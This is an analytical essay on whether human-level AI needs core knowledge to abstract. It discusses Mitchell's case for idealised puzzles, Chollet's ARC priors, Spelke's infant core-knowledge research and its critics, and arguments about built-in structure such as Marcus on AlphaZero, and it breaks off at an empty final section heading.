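# Core Knowledge, Idealised Puzzles and Rich Experience: What Does Human-Level AI Need in Order to Abstract?

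## What exactly is in dispute?

Abstraction means forming a concept or rule from some cases and applying it to new cases that look different. Someone who knows what a bridge over a river is can also understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song, or a leg stretched as a bridge between a couch and a coffee table. These examples come from Melanie Mitchell's *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reviews attempts to give machines this ability. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has worked on the problem since the 1980s.

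Mitchell ended the review by advising other researchers to study abstraction with small, stylised puzzles that require only core knowledge. Core knowledge is the early-developing, non-linguistic understanding of objects, agents, number and space that some psychologists regard as the foundation of human thought. She saw little hope of human-level AI unless machines master it. She also acknowledged an opposing view, that machines gain general abilities only from much richer data or experience, and cited *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019). Felix Hill and his co-authors, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, had trained a simulated agent to follow instructions in a virtual room.

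The two positions conflict on fewer points than they seem to, and a couple of puzzles will make those points easier to see.

### A grid puzzle and a letter puzzle

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the best-known puzzles of this kind, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI). François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made all 1,000 by hand. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the left grid into the right grid in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new left-hand grid, filling in the right-hand grid cell by cell, without a list of answers to choose from. The format is static, so solvers see only finished pictures and cannot try an action to see what it does.

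Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe an easy puzzle on a nine-by-nine grid. Suppose the first pair has a red cell in the third row and third column. In the right-hand grid the red cell is still there, and four yellow cells now touch its corners. A blue cell elsewhere has gained four orange neighbours, directly above, below, left and right of it. In the next pair the red and blue cells are in other places, so noting only which positions changed doesn't help. The rule "coloured cells get four new neighbours" is closer but still produces the wrong grid, because the colour of the centre cell determines both the neighbours' colour and whether they go at its corners or along its sides. A solver with the full rule can complete the test grid wherever its red and blue cells are.

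A puzzle like this is an idealised task, a simplified problem that assumes little knowledge of the world. The solver needs to see a cell as a thing with neighbours and to tell corners from sides, but knowing about rivers, loans or songs doesn't help.

Letter-string analogies are older. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised them in the 1980s, and he and Mitchell, then his graduate student, built a program called Copycat to solve them. In an easy one, **abc** changes to **abd**, and the solver has to change **ijk** in the same way. Most people answer **ijl**, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with its successor. One could just as well replace the last letter with **d** and answer **ijd**, or replace the whole string and answer **abd**. Hofstadter and Gabora (1989) observe in *Synopsis of the Workshop on Humor and Cognition* that few people even think of **ijd**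 and virtually nobody proposes **abd**.

The same change can't be applied directly to **xyz**, because **z** has no successor. Many people treat the alphabet as circular and answer **xya**, but Hofstadter's group deliberately ruled this out in their miniature world to force solvers to reconsider how they had first seen the strings. Some people then answer **xyd**, **xy**, or **xyy**, which replaces **z** with its predecessor. Others notice that **xyz** is at the end of the alphabet just as **abc** is at the beginning. On that view, **a** corresponds to **z** and **c** to **x**. The direction also reverses, so **x** changes to its predecessor, **w**, which gives **wyz**. Relatively few people find this answer, though Hofstadter and Gabora report that most agree it is the most satisfying once they have seen the possibilities.

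Hofstadter calls the switch from successor to predecessor conceptual slippage. *ARCANA* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark for abstraction, explains **wyz** in the same way and likens ARC puzzles to two-dimensional letter-string analogies. The likeness is partial, because the rule in the red-and-blue puzzle applies to the test grid unchanged, whereas **xyz** requires a different rule.

It is also people who judge **wyz** a better answer than **xyd**. Hofstadter and Gabora attribute people's rough agreement on such problems to a common evolutionary history and fairly similar experiences. So even in a world of 26 letters, the standard for "the same way" comes partly from inheritance and partly from experience.

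### What Mitchell argued

Mitchell favours such puzzles mainly because a researcher can state what prior knowledge they require. (A prior is anything a system has before it sees the data, whether designers built it in or it came from earlier training.) For example, under the ban on circular alphabets, the solver may use "successor" but not "**a** follows **z**". Nobody can list all the prior knowledge that a photograph or a newspaper story requires. Mitchell also thinks that photographs and stories mean far more to people than to the machines that process them, and that researchers who forget this will overestimate what a machine has done. She adds the ordinary scientific reason that the first step towards understanding a phenomenon is to isolate it in as idealised a form as possible.

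Mitchell argues that using letters doesn't bring language into the problems, because the letters merely stand for objects that have certain relations to one another. How letters form words and what they look like on the page are irrelevant.

Mitchell concedes that using idealised domains has risks, because "it is not always clear that these domains capture" the real-world phenomena researchers want to model. She still believes that "important general cognitive abilities can be developed using these idealized challenges". Citing a study by Hill and colleagues, she writes that others think such abilities come "only by exposing systems to much richer data or experience".

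Mitchell's statement about human-level AI is part of her next recommendation, which is to use puzzles that need core knowledge and little else, so that researchers can compare machines fairly with one another and with people. She adds that unless AI systems can "master such core, non-linguistic knowledge", there is "little hope of creating anything like human-level AI". She doesn't specify in that sentence how a machine should acquire the knowledge. Fair comparison is a good reason to test machines on core knowledge, but it doesn't show that human-level AI requires such knowledge, since a machine might do badly on the test and still reach human level by some other route. Mitchell presents the claim as her own view and gives no separate argument for it.

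### Why Chollet settled on four priors

Mitchell took the restriction to core knowledge from Chollet, who imposed it in order to measure intelligence. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, allowing for priors, experience and how hard it is to generalise to the tasks, so a score alone is a poor measure of it. If two solvers score equally well but one began with more relevant knowledge or had practised on thousands of similar puzzles, that one has shown less intelligence.

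Anyone comparing a person with a machine therefore has to make sure that both start with the same knowledge. It is hopeless to write down everything an adult knows and hand it to the machine, or to strip the adult of the sense that the world contains separate, countable things. Chollet instead limited the puzzles to a short list of priors, which he wanted "as close as possible to innate human priors", and excluded language and other acquired knowledge. He also wanted to exclude practice, and in a passage that Mitchell quotes with approval, he asks for a test on which nobody can "buy" a good result by generating unlimited training examples. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the ARC contests, still says that it uses core knowledge priors to make the comparison fair and meaningful.

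Chollet drew the list from the work of the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues. It has four entries:

- objectness, which covers picking out distinct things and their properties;
- goal-directedness, which covers agents, their actions and the outcomes they intend;
- numbers and counting;
- basic geometry and topology, which take in spatial relations, connection, containment and geometric transformations.

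Goal-directedness is an odd fit for a test made of still pictures. People may naturally see a pair of grids as the start and end of a purposeful process, but Chollet allowed that solvers might not strictly need the idea of goals. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), from Mitchell's research group, leaves goals out and lists objects, number and geometry as the only knowledge Chollet assumed. This matters because Mitchell counts agents and their goals as one of the four parts of core knowledge, and a high score on static ARC puzzles is weak evidence that a machine has mastered that part.

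The list records what Chollet chose to hold constant to make a comparison fair. It cannot show that machines need core knowledge to become intelligent. Chollet also recommended, as an engineering matter, that designers hard-code core knowledge into general AI systems, but that recommendation needs a justification other than fairness.

### Four claims

The argument between the two camps runs together four claims, which are easier to follow with names.

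1. The mastery claim: human-level AI must master core knowledge.
2. The built-in claim: designers must build that knowledge in.
3. The puzzles-alone claim: a system can learn abstraction from idealised tasks alone.
4. The rich-experience claim: a system needs rich experience, that is, varied natural input such as images, video, language or the results of its own actions.

The mastery claim is about what a machine must end up with and the rich-experience claim is about how it gets there, so both can be true. Perhaps a machine must grasp that a ball behind a sofa still exists to reach human level, and perhaps it can grasp this only after watching or pushing many objects. The built-in claim could be true as well, if a machine needs a head start in addition to rich experience. The claim that puzzles alone are enough conflicts with the rich-experience claim only if both are about abstraction.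 Someone could consistently think that puzzles can teach a machine to abstract and that human-level AI needs rich experience for other purposes, such as finding out what the world contains.

Some people hold the mastery claim without the built-in claim. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) argues that language models lack core knowledge, that nothing in their architecture prevents them from acquiring it, and that developers could supply it by generating large amounts of synthetic training data. Chollet, who advises hard-coding, accepts the built-in claim. Mitchell is closer to the synthetic-data proposal. She counts Copycat's hand-built network of concepts among the program's limitations, and she writes that general abstraction will require machines to "learn core concepts" and then adapt them to many different tasks.

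### Does Mitchell think puzzles are enough?

Her remark that general abilities can be developed "using these idealized challenges" is ambiguous, though it sounds like the puzzles-alone claim. It could mean that a machine will acquire the abilities by practising on puzzles, or that researchers will use puzzles as tests while they work out how to build a machine that has the abilities. The rest of the review supports the second reading.

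Much of her evidence comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s in which the solver picks the figure that completes a three-by-three pattern. Neural networks, unlike people, needed long training to take the test, so researchers wrote programs that generate Raven-style problems in bulk. After training on a corpus of 1.2 million such problems, one network design chose the correct answer from eight options 63 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Critics suspected that the corpus lacked variety, and on a more varied set named RAVEN, the same design scored only 15 per cent.

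RAVEN also turned out to be flawed, because its makers had produced each wrong answer by changing a single attribute of the right one. A solver could therefore find the right answer without looking at the pattern, by picking the most common shape, shading and size among the choices. When other researchers trained a network on the answer choices alone, it scored about 90 per cent, compared with about 84 for college students who saw the whole puzzle.

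Mitchell concludes from this episode that accuracy on a set of puzzles can mislead. She also complains that the networks that do well on Raven's problems after extensive training cannot transfer the skill to any other task, which bears directly on the puzzles-alone claim. She points out that people learn to abstract in the world, and that the test only samples an ability they already have. Given this reasoning, it would be strange for her to expect training on puzzles alone to produce general abstraction.

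Her other recommendations fit the same reading. She wants tasks that need little or no training on examples from the domain itself, because abstraction is essentially the ability to cope with a new case after seeing very few. She wants several different domains at once, so that researchers do not build a system that is good at only one kind of puzzle. She suggests that people's real "training" for analogy is the development of core concepts, much of it in early childhood, and she wants machines likewise to have the relevant concepts before they attempt the puzzles. She does not say what machines should learn these concepts from, so the source could be rich experience, as Hill and colleagues would have it.

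Elsewhere Mitchell is openly sympathetic to the idea. Her essay *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) counts the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the fallacies of AI research, and it reviews the case for embodied cognition, the theory that people's concepts depend on their bodies. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop where she gave the opening talk, summarises her as arguing that intelligence is hard to understand unless one sees the brain as embodied and situated in a particular environment.

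### What Hill and colleagues were attacking

In the paper that Mitchell cites, Hill and colleagues question a different idea, that neural networks should be given special machinery for handling symbols. Many researchers favoured this because earlier studies had trained networks on abstract, single-channel material, such as strings of symbols, and found that they coped badly with new combinations of familiar parts. Hill and colleagues trained an agent with standard components for vision, language and memory in different surroundings, and found that it often generalised better in richer ones. They concluded that the earlier failures might be due to the training material, and wrote that simple stimuli can "stifle potentially important emergent phenomena".

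If that is right, it counts against the puzzles-alone claim. It doesn't affect the mastery claim, because the paper does not discuss core knowledge, and an agent that learns to find, lift and put down objects is arguably learning some of what Mitchell says a machine must have. The results give some support to opponents of the built-in claim, since the agent had no special machinery for symbols, but such machinery is different from knowledge of objects and number.

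Hill and colleagues also claim less than Mitchell attributes to the opposing camp. She summarises that camp as holding that general abilities come "only" from richer data or experience. Hill and colleagues close by saying only that strong generalisation "may emerge" when an agent is situated in a rich environment. They grant that their agent was far from fully systematic and that even their most realistic setting was much simpler than the world. A simulated room with a bed, a tray and a few household objects is still an idealisation, though a less severe one than a grid. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that richness helps.

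Andrew Lampinen, one of the co-authors, later restated the view for cognitive science as a whole. In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) say that simple experiments remain valuable and that researchers should extend them with more natural ones rather than discard them. Mitchell could accept that much. The pair's stronger claim is that anyone who studies generalisation in a simplified setting has to assume that the simplification leaves the problem of generalisation unchanged. They collect cases in which the variety of a system's experience changes how it generalises. So when a model trained on simple data fails, nobody can tell whether the model or the data caused the failure.

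This objection applies to Mitchell's method even if she never held the puzzles-alone claim, because isolating a phenomenon is useful only if it still occurs in isolation. She mentions the risk that it won't in half a sentence and accepts it in order to get started, whereas Hill, Lampinen and their colleagues consider it the central problem.

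## What is core knowledge, and do humans start with it?

Elizabeth Spelke, the Harvard psychologist whose work Chollet drew on, proposed the idea of core knowledge. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue that people start with a handful of separate systems, each concerned with one kind of thing, and build their later skills and beliefs on these. They reject two older views of the human mind. One is that a baby starts with a single, general learning mechanism that picks up whatever regularities the world contains. The other is that evolution has given the mind hundreds of devices for particular jobs.

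### From four systems to six

Spelke and Kinzler listed four systems, for objects, agents, number and places. Mitchell names the same four but calls the last one "space". Spelke and Kinzler also suggested a fifth, for telling members of one's own social group from outsiders. Part of their evidence was a study in which one-year-olds in Boston preferred a snack from a woman who had spoken English over a snack from a woman who had spoken French.

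Spelke (2013) counts geometrical forms as a separate domain from the places people move through. Her book *What Babies Know* (2022) also includes social beings, which makes six systems. The journal printed her summary of the book, *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024), with 25 commentaries and her reply.

| System | What it captures | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things move as connected wholes, on unbroken paths, and affect one another only on contact | Infants follow only about three at once and have no consistent expectations about sand piles or shadows |
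| Places | The distance and direction of surrounding surfaces | Disoriented toddlers ignore a brightly coloured wall |
| Number | The rough size of a set, whether seen or heard | Newborns can tell 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8 |
| Agents | Actions have goals, and agents pursue them efficiently | Three-month-olds don't expect people to reach for objects rather than places |
| Social beings | Individuals share attention and feelings and form lasting ties | Infants under about ten months don't understand giving |
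| Forms | The shapes and uses that distinguish kinds of things, such as trees | Psychologists have studied this system least |

The social system has changed since Spelke and Kinzler described it. It now covers anyone with whom an infant might share an experience, and Spelke attributes racial preferences to growing familiarity with some faces and to beliefs that children pick up later. The list of core systems may well change again, since nine of the commentators wanted additions, including knowledge of liquids and sand.

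Chollet and Mitchell work from the shorter list, but the later split between places and forms matters for their puzzles. Recognising a shape in a coloured grid has more to do with forms than with navigating a room, so the puzzles draw on the part of the theory with the least evidence.

### What makes a system "core"

According to Spelke, a core system works from birth or soon after, and people use it automatically and unconsciously. It stays the same throughout life, whatever a person comes to believe, and many other animals have it too. It is abstract but narrow, capturing a few properties shared by everything in its domain and missing nearly everything else.

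The system for places shows how these marks combine. When experimenters disorient a rat in a rectangular room, it uses the room's shape to search for hidden food, so it searches both the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite. It ignores a white wall that would distinguish them. Disoriented 18-month-olds do the same, although they use coloured walls and toys as landmarks when they know which way they are facing. Adults use landmarks even when disoriented. If the room has none, many adults say they are guessing among all four corners, yet they search only the two that match the room's shape.

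Shared failures of this kind are important evidence because two creatures could succeed at a task by different means, but are less likely to fail at the same odd point by coincidence. Spelke and Kinzler call such failures signature limits. Infants can keep track of about three objects, and monkeys and human adults can track three or four. The same limit appears among the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language reportedly has no number words beyond "two". The Munduruku, another Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers beyond "three", but they compare large sets of dots as accurately as educated French adults.

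Spelke and Mitchell use the word "abstract" in different senses. Spelke calls an object's solidity abstract because nobody can see it directly and because cars and grapes both have it. Mitchell uses "abstraction" to mean forming a new concept or rule from a few cases. An infant could be born with abstract concepts in Spelke's sense and still be poor at forming new ones.

### How psychologists question a baby

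In an older view, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that infants come to understand objects only gradually, after long experience of watching and handling them (described in Slater, 1996). His main evidence was that young infants don't reach or search for something they have just seen hidden. But they might fail because they can't yet plan and carry out a search, so later researchers studied looking, which infants control much earlier.

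In a typical experiment, an infant watches the same event repeatedly until its looking time falls to a set level, a decline psychologists call habituation. The infant then sees two test events, and if it looks longer at one, the experimenter infers that the infant saw that event as the bigger change. In a variant, one of the test events is physically impossible, and experimenters take longer looking as a sign that the event conflicted with something the infant expected.

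In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) tested four-month-olds using habituation. The infants watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a nearer object. Once they had lost interest, they saw either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap where the nearer object had been. Infants who had seen the rod's visible ends move together looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests that they had perceived the original as one connected object. Infants who had seen a stationary rod looked equally at both displays. An adult would assume that the stationary rod was connected too, but these infants seem to have had no expectation either way.

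In a follow-up, Kellman and colleagues moved the infant's chair along with the rod, so that the rod stayed in the same place in the infant's view. The infants still perceived a connected rod. When the chair moved and the rod stayed still, they did not, even though the rod's image now shifted across their view. Their perception of a connected rod therefore depended on whether the rod was really moving through the room.

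In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) asked whether infants know that a completely hidden object still exists. Five-month-old infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box were not there. The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event.

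The design guards against the objection that the infants were simply drawn to new movements. They had already grown tired of the full swing, and the shorter swing was new. If they had cared only about new movements, they should have looked longer at the shorter swing, which was the possible event.

### Does longer looking mean surprise?

That safeguard fails if infants sometimes prefer what is familiar. They often do before they have finished taking something in, so an infant who was not yet tired of the full swing might keep watching it because it was familiar. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested this explanation on 36 infants. One group got used to a full swing with no block behind the screen, another to a 120-degree swing that stopped at a block, and a third to a full swing that seemed to pass through the block. Every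 infant then saw all three events and a 120-degree swing with no block. Because events familiar to some infants were new to others, the experimenters could separate the effect of familiarity from that of impossibility. They concluded that preferences for the new and the familiar explained the looking times.

In their commentary on Spelke's book, Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler extend the complaint to looking-time research in general. They object that the method reduces everything an infant does to one number, which is meaningful only when averaged over a group. Researchers describe long looking as surprise, but infants' faces often show no surprise. They also cite an eye-tracking study of the rod display. Infants who had looked at the rod's visible ends later treated the two short rods as new, whereas infants who had looked mostly at the box or the background did not. Whether a baby perceives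 one rod may therefore depend on where it looks, and group averages hide this.

Spelke replies that looking is a form of exploration, and almost the only one available to infants who cannot yet crawl or grasp. She adds that her conclusions about objects never rested on looking alone, because studies of infants' reaching, including reaching in the dark, led to the same conclusions. This is a good answer to the charge that looking times cannot be interpreted. It helps less with the question of where knowledge begins, because three-month-olds cannot yet reach for objects, so most of the reaching evidence must come from older babies.

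The rotating-screen experiment is thus weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The overall evidence that infants know something about hidden objects is stronger, because it comes from several methods with different weaknesses.

### Could infants have learned it?

A four-month-old has spent much of its waking life watching things move. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) used a similar screen with younger infants, but even they had had more than three months to learn.

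Newborns are a better test, but their results are mixed. They perceive a partly hidden rod as one object if it moves in rapid jumps, as under a strobe light, but not if it moves slowly and smoothly. Giorgio Vallortigara, a neuroscientist who studies newly hatched chicks, argues that human newborns have the ability but that their perception of motion is too immature for ordinary tests to reveal it. An ability can indeed be innate and still not work at birth, but this makes the claim harder to refute, because one can always blame a newborn's failure on immature vision.

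The evidence on number is more direct. Newborns who hear sequences of 4 or 12 syllables look longer at a picture with the matching number of objects, but they fail when the numbers are 4 and 8. By six months infants can tell 4 from 8, and they can do rough subtraction. If ten objects go behind a screen and five come out, infants look longer when the screen rises to reveal ten objects than when it reveals five.

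Spelke considers a system innate if it works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things that system deals with. This definition allows for a good deal of activity before birth. The eyes of fetal mice, which have not yet seen anything, produce waves of activity that resemble what an animal sees as it moves forward. Spelke suggests that a fetal brain may likewise simulate solid bodies moving and colliding. If so, the brain would partly train itself on activity it generates, and the line between built-in and learned knowledge would be less clear than the claim that core knowledge is built in implies. This is still a conjecture, and *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* leaves the question of innateness open.

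The dispute over the "visual cliff" shows how easily people can mistake perception for knowledge. Eleanor Gibson, who taught Spelke, Adolph and Schmuckler, built this glass-covered platform, which has a shallow step on one side and an apparent drop on the other. Rats reared in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw it, and crawling babies refused to cross it. Spelke uses these results to argue that depth perception is innate. Adolph and Schmuckler accept that sensitivity to depth may appear very early, but they point out that seeing a drop is different from knowing that one's own body can't manage it. Infants who have just learned to walk will step over a real edge, and by the 2000s Gibson herself believed that infants learn to avoid drops.

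### Infants who prefer helpers

The most striking claims about infants concern morality. In one experiment, a character tries and fails to climb a hill while one character helps it and another does not. Afterwards, six-month-olds tended to reach for the helper, and three-month-olds tended to look at it. Some psychologists concluded that babies judge others by how they treat third parties. But ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, later repeated the experiment on a large scale and found no preference for the helper.

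Spelke doubted the original interpretation. She suggested that infants might be drawn to the helper because it ended a tedious series of failures and let something new happen, and she thinks that moral judgement develops through learning. The failed replication therefore doesn't undermine her six systems, though it does remove important evidence for an inborn moral sense. It is also a reason to be cautious about other findings from small groups of infants. Spelke notes that experiments on whether objects move continuously sometimes fail to replicate when infants watch videos. She suspects that video editing is the cause, since things on screens do jump about, and most of the original studies used real objects.

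### Where core knowledge ends

Some critics accept most of the experiments but question whether core knowledge is a distinct kind of thing. Kaicher and colleagues point out that infants have other abilities that appear early, work automatically and occur in other animals. These include categorical perception, which makes people hear a continuous range of sounds as separate consonants, and the learning of simple rules. Spelke answers that core systems contain knowledge about particular kinds of things, whereas categorical perception helps the mind process anything. She agrees that infants need both.

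Rule learning may be the more important of the two examples for a debate about abstraction. Infants who have repeatedly heard "pi la pi" and "du no du" respond to "ta ku ku" as something new, but not to "ta ku ta". They have found a pattern and recognised it in syllables they had never heard, which is a very simple form of abstraction and similar to solving a letter-string puzzle. Rule learning isn't one of Spelke's six systems, so a machine given all six might still lack the ability that Mitchell most wants to explain.

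Another doubt is whether core systems stay the same throughout life, as they are supposed to, because people's sense of approximate number becomes sharper with age and schooling. Six-month-olds need one set to be twice as large as the other to tell them apart, whereas adults can manage with a difference of 15 to 30 per cent. Spelke replies that the number system itself may be exact and unchanging, and that the errors may come from the perception and memory that feed into it. She concedes that current evidence can't settle this. For now, that makes her claim of constancy about number hard to test.

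### How far is it non-linguistic?

Core knowledge can't depend on language, because newborns and animals have at least some of it. It is much less clear what people can do with this knowledge before they learn to talk, and Spelke thinks language plays a large role in how they use it.

One of her examples is an experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey. Ten-month-old infants watched a toy duck and a shoe come out from opposite sides of a screen, one at a time. When the screen was removed, they were no more surprised to see one object than to see two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different, but they didn't use the difference to work out that there were two objects. In later studies, a speaker named the objects as they appeared. Infants expected two objects after hearing "Look, a truck" and "Look, a duck", but not after hearing "Look, a toy" twice.

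Spelke supposes that such results occur because the core systems compete for attention, so a young infant can use only one at a time. Language gives children a way to combine what the separate systems represent, since a word such as "duck" refers both to a solid thing that moves and to a thing with a certain shape. She thinks this is a large part of why human children learn so much more than other animals.

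Experiments with disoriented adults provide some support. These adults normally use a coloured wall as a landmark, but if they have to do a verbal task at the same time, they rely mainly on the shape of the room, as toddlers do. But Spelke and Kinzler report that a spatial task has the same effect, so the cause may be a general lack of spare attention.

Evidence from brain damage seems to point the other way. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews studies of severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain injury. People with it can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others think. Xie and Alanwar conclude that language is for communication and that thinking happens elsewhere.

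The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The people in these studies had used language for years before they lost it, so they may have needed words to form their concepts but not to use them later. The evidence from aphasia challenges Spelke's view only if she means that adults still combine ideas in language. People who grew up without a full language are a better test of whether children need words to form the concepts.

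### Carey on going beyond core knowledge

Carey accepts most of Spelke's evidence and has given the most detailed account of what core knowledge lacks. In her commentary, she argues that core systems represent the world roughly as a picture or a map does. A picture of a table with no dog on it contains no symbol for "no dog". She argues that core knowledge likewise has no symbols for "not", "all" or "same", even when it represents things that are the same.

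The syllable experiments illustrate the difference. Infants who hear strings of two, three or four identical syllables treat a string that ends in a different syllable as new, but they fail with strings of five or six. Length shouldn't matter if they had learned the rule "all the syllables are the same", but it would if they were holding a copy of the pattern in memory and ran out of room.

Children take a surprisingly long time to understand "same" and "different" as words for relations. Many two-year-olds say the words, but almost none understand them in this way. Fewer than half of three-year-olds do, and about 80 per cent of four-year-olds. At these ages, the proportion of children who can match cards by the rule "all the same" or "not all the same" is about equal to the proportion who understand the words. Carey takes this as a sign that learning the word makes the rule available. But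 the match is only between percentages of children, and it would also occur if another ability developed at that age and helped with both.

She thinks that children acquire new sets of concepts through a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A child first learns a group of words and how they relate, and only later works out what they stand for. For example, a child can recite "one, two, three, four, five" before knowing what "five" means. The core systems alone cannot supply the meaning, because one can track only about three objects and the other gives only rough amounts. The ordered list holds a place for each exact number until the child understands that every step along the list adds one.

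If Carey is right, it is misleading to say that Chollet's puzzles need only core knowledge. A rule such as "recolour every shape that is not the same as the others" contains "every", "not" and "same". On her account, people get symbols for these from language, which the people who solve the puzzles have already learned, even though the puzzles contain no words.

Spelke rejects such a sharp division. She points to rats that meet an unexpected barrier on a familiar route. While a rat pauses, the brain cells that normally mark its position fire in sequences that match several ways around the barrier, and then the rat chooses one. The rat, which has no language, seems to be comparing possibilities built from separate parts. But this doesn't show that rats have anything like the concepts "not" or "all", which Carey's argument is mainly about.

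### From infants to machines

Vallortigara offers an evolutionary reason for inborn knowledge. An animal that had to learn by trial and error that hidden parts of objects exist would need a long time and risk mistakes. He thinks AI systems could also benefit from starting with some priors. But a machine in training can make millions of mistakes without being hurt, and it can take in far more examples than an infant sees in four months. It may therefore be able to learn things that an infant would learn too slowly or at too much risk. So even conclusive proof that core knowledge is innate in people would not settle whether AI needs it built in.

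Finding that infants learn everything about objects in their first few months would not settle the question either. They would still be learning with a human brain and from a human body's experience, and a neural network trained on text or pictures has neither.

The mastery claim is just as hard to derive from infants. People do seem to have some grasp of objects and number before they acquire language, mathematics or science, but other orders of development might also work. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* argues that language models are unreliable because they lack these early foundations, and it admits that the argument assumes machines and people build complex abilities in broadly the same way. If human-level intelligence can arise in more than one way, a machine might reach it without anything like infancy. We need experiments on machines to find out whether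 those that lack core knowledge run into trouble.

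## Does human-level AI need core knowledge?

Mitchell gives no separate argument for her view that human-level AI must master core knowledge. Other researchers have offered reasons that could support it, and their premises are specific enough to examine one at a time.

### How a child learns a new video game

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) ask how people learn new tasks so quickly. A child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game can tell that the figure on the screen is an agent that seeks rewards and avoids harm, and can then work out which other objects are good and which are bad. The child also expects objects in the game to be solid and to keep existing, like objects outside the game.

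Lake and colleagues call this early understanding "start-up software". It consists of intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, which roughly match Spelke's systems for objects and agents. Their argument has three steps:

1. People learn new tasks from much less data than AI systems need.
2. They can do so partly because they already understand objects and agents, which lets them dismiss most of the possible explanations of what they see.
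3. A machine that is to learn as people do therefore needs a similar understanding before it starts.

The first step compares people with the AI systems of 2016. A present-day language model can also pick up a task from a few examples, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. Lake and colleagues support the second step by pointing out that an ability present early in childhood is available before the child attempts harder tasks, and is more likely to be a foundation for them. But an ability can be available without helping the child learn those tasks. To show that it speeds up learning, an experimenter would have to remove it and see whether learning slows, which is easier with a machine than with a person.

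Lake and colleagues also draw a narrower conclusion than Mitchell does. They take no position on whether start-up software is innate or learned, and they say that their article has "little pertinence" to AI research that doesn't try to imitate people. They cite a well-known textbook's remark that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. So their argument shows at most that a machine needs core knowledge to learn as people do, from as little data. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, would consider that ability central, but a company that can train a model on a million examples of a task might not need it.

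In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, the philosopher Buckner (2023) describes the reply from senior researchers at DeepMind. They wanted agents that "learn and think for themselves" with little hand-engineering, and they expected such agents to acquire knowledge of particular domains on their own. They denied that designers must supply the start-up software, but an agent might still need to acquire it.

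### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, did the same for chess and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) argued that these programs were weaker evidence than they seemed for the view that a machine can do without built-in knowledge.

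Marcus writes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats for representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be almost nothing, such as a rule for strengthening whatever brings reward.

DeepMind's programs had much more built in. Their designers supplied the rules of each game, the layout of the board, and Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible moves and replies and keeps statistics on how they turn out. The networks contained convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector everywhere on the board, so they can recognise a pattern learned in one corner when it appears in another. For Go, the designers added a routine that exploits the board's symmetry, but they left it out for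 chess, where rotating the board changes the position.

From these facts Marcus builds an argument for innate machinery in AI:

1. Programs that DeepMind presented as blank slates contained a lot of built-in structure.
2. This structure helps to explain why they succeeded.
3. More varied tasks would require more kinds of structure, so general AI will probably need a rich set of it.

The first premise is hard to dispute. To support the second, Marcus compares AlphaZero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no tree search and no built-in rules. He supposes that this system could not have mastered Go. He also suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go and did not report the failure, but he has no evidence of such a trial.

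Marcus calls the positive part of his case the weaker part. Drawing partly on Spelke's work, he proposes ten things that AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, places and paths, a grasp of causes, and a way to weigh costs against benefits. But he acknowledges that nobody has searched systematically for the built-in knowledge that would help across many tasks, and he leaves open whether general AI needs anything like the human set. In a public debate in 2017, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus replies that LeCun is best known for his work on convolution, which LeCun justified in 1989 by saying that good generalisation usually requires some prior knowledge of the task.

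### Sutton and Buckner on built-in knowledge

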